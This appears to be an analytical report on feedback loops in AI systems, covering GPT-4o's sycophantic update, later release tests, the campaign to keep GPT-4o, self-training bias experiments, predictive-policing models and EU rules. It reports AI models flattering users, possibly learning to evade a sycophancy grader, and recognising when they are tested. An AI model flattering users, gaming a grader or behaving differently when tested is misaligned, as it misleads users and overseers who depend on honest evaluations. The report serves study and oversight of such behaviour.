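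Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule testers' "vibe checks". Taken alone, the update that went wrong makes a strong case for giving testers a veto, but the value of a veto also depends on how often they object to sound updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and testers object to 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, an automatic veto would block 7 faulty ones and 18 sound ones.

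When testers object to an update, it would be better to delay the launch while someone finds out what they noticed and designs a test for it. In April 2025, a few days of testing the model's changed tone might have turned a vague feeling into a measurement of sycophancy.

A longer trial is useful if people tire of flattery. Suppose an update adds 3 percentage points to approval in the first week, and its effect then falls by 2 points a week. A seven-day test like Meta's would record the 3-point gain, but by the fourth week the new version would be 3 points behind the old one. OpenAI updated GPT-4o rarely enough that it could have tested each update for a month. Cursor could not do this within its five-hour cycle, but it could keep some users on an older version and compare the two over a longer period.

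A staged release would have reduced the number of people affected. OpenAI took about a day to give everyone the update and two more to recognise the problem. If it had held the update at 5% of users for those two days, the update would have reached about 25 million weekly users instead of 500 million. But the A/B test was already a small first stage, and it had not clearly revealed the problem. A second stage would have helped only if it had been large enough to expose rare failures or if OpenAI had measured something new.

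The rollback worked fairly well and ended the episode within about five days, but it could not retract advice that people had already acted on.

### What developers have changed since

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating false information as fact) as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In the first account, it had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

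The sycophancy tests were in place by August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, gives sycophancy scores for answers in conversations resembling real traffic. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of GPT-5, which it had not done in its April A/B tests. In a random sample of the main model's answers, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

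However, the company had also used the sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the offline test was no longer independent. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning what the grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this objection. It accepts that removing blatant flattery is a large improvement, but warns that training against it may in time produce flattery that people don't recognise. The A/B figures are better evidence than the offline ones because they come from real conversations, but a grader that misses subtle flattery would miss it there too. Human readers whose judgments are never used in training could check for flattery that the grader misses.

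GPT-5 also added a feedback loop to ChatGPT. A router selects which model answers each message, and OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include measured correctness, users' preferences and when they switch models. A test on launch day cannot cover changes to the router from later training.

Later tests covered harms that may develop over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of October 3, 2025, for which the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts. The company reports that answers falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations became 65–80% less common. It also created a test for emotional reliance, in which a user comes to depend on the chatbot for support.

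For GPT-5.5 Instant, released in 2026, OpenAI used simulated users to hold long conversations with the model and checked every answer instead of only the last. It reports that declines on the emotional-reliance test were not statistically significant. That is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect a real decline. For example, if a fault doubles from 3% to 6% of conversations and a developer tests each version on 200 conversations, the test would miss the change about 70% of the time.

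Monitoring after release also led OpenAI to withdraw a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring found that more of the model's traffic was triggering content flags, a signal that did not depend on users disliking the answers.

On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings after observing that users preferred faster responses. It also mistakenly shortened the thinking time at a third setting, meant for extended reasoning, and did not restore it until February 4. Comparing all the settings before and after the change would probably have caught the error.

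OpenAI has only partly kept its promise to explain limitations. Its release note for a voice upgrade in June 2025 lists known problems, including occasional drops in audio quality. The notes for updates to ChatGPT's tone between January and May 2026 list none, though several describe what the company was trying to improve. The March update reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. Such phrases might well lead more users to keep chatting, but OpenAI doesn't say where they came from. The notes also leave out updates the company decided not to release, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has used its new power to block a launch over a model's personality.

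OpenAI now uses blocking tests more clearly in its work on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had to pass alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI adopted these measures because of the model's ability to hack and to act without supervision, so they are weak evidence about how the company handles flattery. The card does report better results on emotional reliance among users under 18. It also warns that not observing failures does not prove a model is reliable, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

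Anthropic has also published sycophancy figures. Its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1, according to the online fact-check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). In a study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic's automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a company statement quoted by Willison. A release test that reported only the overall rate could pass a model that was sycophantic in more than a third of conversations on one subject.

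All these figures come from the companies that built the models. Georgetown Law (2025) proposes independent evaluation, audits and public disclosure as further checks on sycophancy. Outside testers would have less to gain from a favourable result, but a company would have to give them early access and delay the release while they test.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

User approval can preserve a model's behaviour even when it isn't used in training, because a company may keep an old model that its customers like. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

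The campaigners wanted the version of GPT-4o that GPT-5 had replaced, not the update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. By OpenAI's measurements, that version was still nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5's main model. Users had also had a long time to get used to GPT-4o. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except possibly the original, which the comparison leaves out.

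*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described relying on it for work, with some posts doing both. Others objected to losing the choice of model. A developer who treated every post as approval of GPT-4o's manner would misread many of them. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, which cannot represent hundreds of millions of users.

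Some observers regard users' attachment to a model as a danger in itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If a company keeps the model in response, more people have time to become attached, and retiring it gets harder. Professional users who had built their work around GPT-4o had more ordinary reasons to object, and a longer transition would have been a sensible correction for them.

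The protest also influenced later models. OpenAI (2026) writes that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that the company gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Such changes can correct a model that is too cold, or they can bring back some of the flattery that GPT-5's training had removed. The announcement includes no sycophancy scores, which would help show which of these happened. The controls at least let people choose a warmer chatbot without changing the default for everyone.

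In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though if that figure includes free users who could not select it, the share among those who could was higher. The campaign to keep the model continued, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accuses OpenAI of breaking promises about how long it would remain available. This time OpenAI did retire the model, on February 13. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) quotes users mourning it.

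## Checking whether a loop has entrenched a bias

An entrenched bias survives retraining because the biased system keeps producing the data that preserve it. To prove entrenchment, the developer has to show how the system's outputs affect its later training. Finding the same bias in five successive versions is not enough, since all five may have inherited it from the same original training data. The outputs can become training data directly, or determine where people look for errors. The errors can also fall on people who rarely report them, so nobody corrects the bias.

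### When outputs become training data

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a model that tags photographs. Some people tag their pictures by hand and others accept the model's tags. The developer later collects both kinds of photograph from the internet to train the next version. If the model tends to tag female doctors as nurses, the next version learns from those mistakes.

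In Taori and Hashimoto's setting, the first model learns only from human labels. Each later round adds m examples that people labelled and k that the latest model labelled, and the developer retrains from scratch on all the data so far. The researchers express a bias as an average, such as the share of pictures tagged "nurse", and measure how far it drifts from the original human data.

The drift depends on how the model labels ambiguous pictures. Suppose two thirds of the pictures show nurses, one third show doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the most likely label will label everyone a nurse, raising the share of nurse labels from 67% to 100%. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it learned will keep that share at 67%, but it will label only 56% of the pictures correctly, compared with 67% for the first model.

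Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the average bias in the model's outputs stays within δ of the bias in its training data, whatever labels those data contain. They prove that the total drift then never exceeds

(m + k)/m · δ,

provided that δ does not grow as the dataset does. A short calculation shows where this limit comes from. After many rounds, the original data make up a tiny part of the total. A fraction k/(m+k) of the data carries the model's drift D, the human labels carry none, and retraining adds up to δ. The drift stops growing when

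D = k/(m+k) · D + δ,

which gives D = (m+k)/m · δ. New human labels act as a correcting loop against a steady push of δ. If people label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ. If they label a fifth, it is 5δ, and if they label none, there is no limit.

In the most stable experiment, an image classifier learned from a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When the model labelled half of the new pictures, the share rose by 0.3 points. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset grew tenfold, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the drift.

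A model that labels people and activities in photographs did much worse. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities for which people had labelled 60–80% of the subjects as female. The average was 70% female, but the first model already predicted 90%. That puts δ at about 20 points, so the bound allows a drift of 40 to 100 points, which rules out almost nothing. After 16 rounds, the model predicted 97% female if it had supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% if it had supplied half. Its predictions for activities with a male majority became more male in the same way.

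Most of this bias arose in the first round of ordinary training, before any feedback, and the loop added only 5 to 7 points. But by round 16 of the 80% case, the model had labelled 64,000 of the 100,000 pictures. If about 94% of its labels for these activities were female, the loop had raised their female share in the whole dataset from 70% to about 85%. A perfectly calibrated training method introduced then would reproduce the 85%.

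Taori and Hashimoto also retrained GPT-2, an early language model, partly on its own sentence completions. They used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model picked its words partly at random, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 marks per completion in 13 rounds. When it used beam search, which looks for the likeliest text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the bound predicted. They had estimated δ from the first model alone, and it may not stay that small under beam search. Deliberately overfitting the model to its training data cut the final average to 0.8, but few developers would want this remedy because it made the model far worse at predicting new text.

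### Growth and persistence in newer models

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written professional biographies. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies that it had generated or completed. In one method, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so about half of the text was its own. In the other, it was given three human-written examples and generated whole biographies.

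After each round, the model had to identify professions from human-written biographies. The gender gap in the table combines the differences between its success rates for men and for women in each of 28 professions. Before self-training, the gap was 13.2 and the model scored 42.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Self-training method | Gender gap after round 1 | Gender gap after round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
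|---|---|---|---|
| Completed biographies, restarting each round | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Whole biographies, restarting each round | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Completed biographies, continuing from the last model | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Whole biographies, continuing from the last model | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The changes tended to follow existing stereotypes. In the run that continued from the last model on completed biographies, the gap moved further in women's favour for nurses and in men's favour for professors. Other tests of the same run gave mixed results. One measure of bias doubled, but the model preferred stereotyped sentences to their alternatives slightly less often, with the rate falling from 57.8% to 55.6%.

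Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias can grow before the usual measures show any damage. Their first round supports this, since the gender gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points while MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6. The later rounds support it less well, because by the end one model's MMLU score was about what guessing would produce, which any developer would have noticed. They also point out that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, kept improving. That is expected, though, because they calculated it on each round's training text, which the model had partly written.

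The gap also rose and fell by as much as four points between consecutive rounds, so these results are better evidence of an early rise than of steady growth.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. They found that the traits rarely grew stronger. When they trained models to imitate those outputs and restarted from the original model each time, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. It rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents.

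The rare increases were sensitive to small changes in the training setup. In one experiment with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first dataset contained 24 examples but almost disappeared when it contained 26. Models whose trait grew in this kind of training also tended to become incoherent, and one eventually replied almost entirely in lucky emojis.

Traits grew reliably only under continual preference training, in which each version started from its predecessor and learned to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this. The result fits the amplification formula, in which changes accumulate unless a fixed reference model limits them. Roe and colleagues assumed that users always prefer the newer model, but real users may not.

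A bias can become entrenched without growing. When models learn by imitation, a trait at worst persists, but with enough training examples, one lasted for at least 20 cycles even though its original examples appeared only in the first. A developer who watched only for growth would miss a harmful bias that behaved this way.

### When the system decides where to look

A developer with few reviewers may send them wherever earlier reviews found the most errors. Police forces do something similar when they use software to choose where to patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the resulting loop with an urn of coloured balls.

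In the urn model, one police officer covers two areas. The urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the crimes recorded in each. Every morning someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area, so the officer learns nothing about the other area that day. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

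Suppose both areas have the same amount of crime, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Patrols find more crime in A only because they go there more often. A's share will settle at a random value, most likely within ten points of 60%, with no tendency to move towards 50%. If the officer instead chose an area each day by tossing a fair coin, the new records would approach an even split.

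If the crime rates differ at all, the urn model eventually assigns every patrol to the area with more crime. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second area has 52% of the crime but eventually gets all the patrols. But reaching this limit can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts evenly split reaches a 90–10 split only after the quieter area's record has grown about 3.5 billion-fold. A system that discards old records drifts much faster, because the total stops growing and newly found crimes keep their influence. The simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, used only the previous 180 days of data.

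Ensign and colleagues also used figures for drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one area and 7 in another, although the first had only 61% of the two areas' drug crime, judging by estimates of drug use. The researchers simulated assigning patrols by drawing balls from an urn that lost about 1% of its balls each day. Eventually, every patrol went to the first area.

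Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report at the true rate, the formula in the paper gives the first area about 66% of patrols, which is still above 61% but far from 100%.

The proposed correction discards some of what patrols find. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the crimes found there and only 10% of those found in B. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, an average day then adds

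0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.0090 balls for A and 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.0099 for B,

which is the true ratio of 10 to 11. Dividing each find by the chance of a visit has the same effect without discarding data. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's data in this way, its predictions varied around the right ratio, though with a lot of noise. The correction needs at least occasional visits to every area, since no weighting can recover crimes from a place that nobody checks. It also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere.

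### How far the urn describes real policing

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) object in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most predictive policing software learns from crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, not from arrests. They analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas. The map came from either the software or a human analyst, selected at random, and the officers did not know which.

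The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the software chose the target areas and days when it did not (p = 0.70). Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled when the software chose them, but many more crimes also took place there, so arrests per crime were similar or lower.

This result is good evidence that using the software's map on a given day did not change the racial mix of arrests, but much weaker evidence about a loop. Software days and analyst days alternated at random within the same divisions, so if patrols affected the crime records, both the software and the analysts could draw on those records afterwards. A bias that built up over months could therefore have appeared on both kinds of day, and the comparison would have cancelled it out.

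Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with, and that pessimism may be justified if software learns from arrests or from offences that police have discretion to pursue. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* adds that the 2015 study reporting the trial's effect on crime had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol.

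*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to areas with high recorded crime. Across 300 simulated days in Baltimore, the software was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster. Both methods produced feedback loops, so replacing the software with a simpler rule would not remove the problem. In some runs, the bias sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, contrary to earlier findings from other cities.

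Semsar and colleagues also discuss a 2022 simulation that distributed crime at random but sent patrols only to the ten top-ranked regions. Hot spots still formed within 48 days and disappeared when the researchers removed the feedback. A developer who investigates only the ten most common faults each month may create a similar pattern.

An AI system resembles the urn if reviewers find most of the errors and their past finds determine where they look next. If users find most of the errors, the system resembles the burglary software, and the developer depends on different groups of users reporting errors at similar rates.

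### When some people report less

Crime reporting rates can differ enough between districts to skew a system's predictions even if it never uses arrest data. Semsar and colleagues describe a study of Bogotá that simulated crimes across the city, then removed some according to how often victims in each district report them. The software predicted fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever their true crime rate.

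A worked example shows how the same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose each user receives one answer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 15% |
| Errors | 500 | 150 |
| Share of errors reported | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected reports | 10 | 0.75 |
| Reports per 1,000 users | 1 | 0.75 |

A queue that puts the most-reported faults first will deal with group A's problem. Group B has about a 47% chance of sending no reports, and its fault never reaches the top of the queue as long as larger groups send more. Adjusting for group size does not help, because group B sends 25% fewer reports per user than group A and so looks better served, although its error rate is three times as high.

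Dividing the 0.75 expected reports by the reporting rate of 0.005 gives the correct number of errors, 150. But the developer can't know the reporting rate without finding errors that nobody reported.

The gap can also reinforce itself. Each correction improves the system for group A, while group B's users may stop reporting errors or leave. Taori and Hashimoto point to research on recommendation systems in which minority groups were crowded out and stopped using a platform. If half of group B left, its expected reports would fall below 0.4, and the problem would look smaller because fewer users would encounter it.

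*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) explains that a crime can be missing from the data because no one reported it or because the police did not record it. It cites research in Kensington which found that police tended to reject reports from the white working class, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. Complaints about AI systems can be lost in the same two ways, since a user may not send one, or a reviewer who reads the user's language poorly may dismiss it.

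Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey shows which ChatGPT users are more likely to send feedback, but not what share of errors each group reports. To measure that, someone would have to inspect a random sample of the answers each group received and count how many of the errors users had reported.

### Meta's replies to Hindi speakers

Meta found and repaired a bias of this kind in its character chatbots. Nie and colleagues report that the model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and sometimes added unrequested English translations. The reward model was part of the cause because it favoured English replies to Hindi messages. Further training against that reward would have strengthened the bias, because better answers in Hindi would have received too little reward to counteract it.

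The team collected failures from live conversations and used them to build examples for fine-tuning and preference training. It also gathered extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a deliberately hard test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%. Because the test was hard, 75% was probably much higher than the rate in ordinary Hindi conversations.

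Correcting the reward model mattered because new examples alone would have left the pressure towards English in place. Logged conversations may have added to that pressure. The team's emoji experiment showed that Meta's chatbots copy the style of earlier turns, so English replies in the logs could have trained later versions to answer Hindi speakers in English.

Meta also considers language when it samples conversations for training. It can match the sample to traffic or to a target set in advance. Matching traffic keeps a small group's share small, but a target can raise it.

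This repair shows that targeted data can remove a bias even after many rounds of training. However, this bias was unusually easy to measure because software can tell English from Hindi. If the model gave Hindi speakers worse advice in perfect Hindi, the bias would be much harder to find.

### When users come to share the bias

Fresh human judgments can correct a bias only if the people who make them have not picked it up from the model. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system reproduced its racial preferences almost exactly. Such decisions will look like independent human data to a developer who later trains on them.

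Under Taori and Hashimoto's formula, the limit on drift is 5δ if people label 1,000 of every 5,000 new examples. If half of those labels copy the model's output, only 500 are independent, and the limit doubles to 10δ.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* whether this kind of loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. In their mathematical model, one AI and N−1 people estimate an unknown number. Each round, every person makes a new, imperfect measurement and combines it with the AI's stated belief, which they give a weight of λ₂. The AI combines everyone's stated beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, but has no measurements of its own to protect it from people's errors.

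People treat the AI as an independent source, although its belief already contains theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs and passes them back again. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N−1) · λ₁ · λ₂.

If this number is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone converges on the truth as new measurements arrive. If it is above 1, the confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. Errors in the early measurements then determine what everyone believes, and later evidence cannot correct them. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 in each direction are enough to push the number above 1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

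That threshold is low because the AI adds up the confidence of all its users. If it instead gave each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to shrink as a group grows.

In another set of simulations, copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from real arguments on Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority summarised everyone's views, and the simulated people then updated their own. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

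Some convergence was likely because the simulated people received no outside evidence and were told how much to trust the authority. The move to an extreme is more surprising, but it may reflect how this language model summarises and revises opinions. The simulation also did not retrain any model.

Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts typically were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They then tested whether the trend in diversity changed abruptly when the site switched to a new version of a GPT model.

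On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could test. The longer trends were less consistent, as diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six diversity measures pointed to a loss after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant.

The analysis cannot establish that a feedback loop caused the losses. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and a change in its abilities or style could alter what people ask about even if its developer used no new user data. Qiu and colleagues could not compare the new version with an otherwise identical one trained without such data. They also had to assume that WildChat's users resembled the people whose conversations OpenAI trained on.

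Even a proven loss of diversity would not amount to lock-in, because people may ask about a narrower range of subjects without changing their minds. Researchers also can't tell from the messages whether people's beliefs are false or hard to change. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some participants.

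### Checks for entrenchment

The most direct test is to train two versions of the model that differ only in whether their training data include material that the deployed system influenced. If the bias is weaker in the version trained without that material, the loop is helping to preserve the bias. Training twice is expensive, and developers may not know which data the system influenced, so they also need cheaper checks.

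One check is to break results down by group and compare them from version to version. An overall average can hide two biases that grow in opposite directions. Suppose one version of a model labels 70% of people in cooking pictures and 30% of people in repair pictures as female, and a later version labels 97% and 3% as female. If the two activities are equally common, the average is 50% for both versions.

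Checking for bias by language is fairly simple, but checking by ethnicity or health may require sensitive personal data. Recent amendments to the EU AI Act extend the legal basis for some processing of such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Reviewers can find errors without waiting for reports by checking randomly chosen answers. In the worked example, reviewers who read 200 random answers from each group would expect to find 10 errors in group A and 30 in group B, and would have about a 92% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A single random sample of 400 answers from all traffic would include only about 36 from group B, so the developer should sample each group separately. Comparing the errors with the reports would also show how much each group under-reports.

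If an AI model does the inspecting, as in Meituan's CARE system, people should also check a random sample of its verdicts, since the model may share the bias.

Randomising some outputs lets a developer learn about answers the system would otherwise never give. For example, the system could choose at random between acceptable answers in a small share of conversations and record the probability of each choice. The developer could then weight each user's reaction by one over that probability, much as Ensign and colleagues correct for uneven patrols. A reaction to an answer with a 5% chance of appearing would count 20 times, so a few unusual reactions could distort the result. Randomisation also gives some users an answer that the system ranks lower, which may be fine for tone but not for medical advice.

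The developer also needs a fixed outside reference, such as a set of cases that people labelled without seeing the model's answers and that are never used in training. Proskurina and colleagues could detect the growing gender gap because they tested every version on human-written biographies. Testing on such a set also reveals slow drift, which comparisons with only the previous version can miss.

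A fixed reference becomes outdated as facts, language and users change. The developer can add new cases from people who have not seen the system's answers and keep the old ones for comparison. Such people will get harder to find as more people use AI, so it makes sense to collect human judgments before a system is released widely.

### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must design them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also take appropriate measures to mitigate any such feedback loops. The article does not require a particular test or set a limit on how much bias may remain.

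The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses, so the rule does not cover an ordinary chatbot unless it is used for a high-risk purpose. The wording most clearly covers a system that learns while in use. It is less clear how far the rule applies to a system that a developer retrains separately and releases as a new version.

The rule was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27 postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. The rule will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 and to those built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act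 when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to set out how developers can comply. Once the EU publishes those standards in its Official Journal, a developer who follows them will be legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The standards may therefore determine in practice whether a developer has to inspect random samples, compare groups or keep an outside reference.
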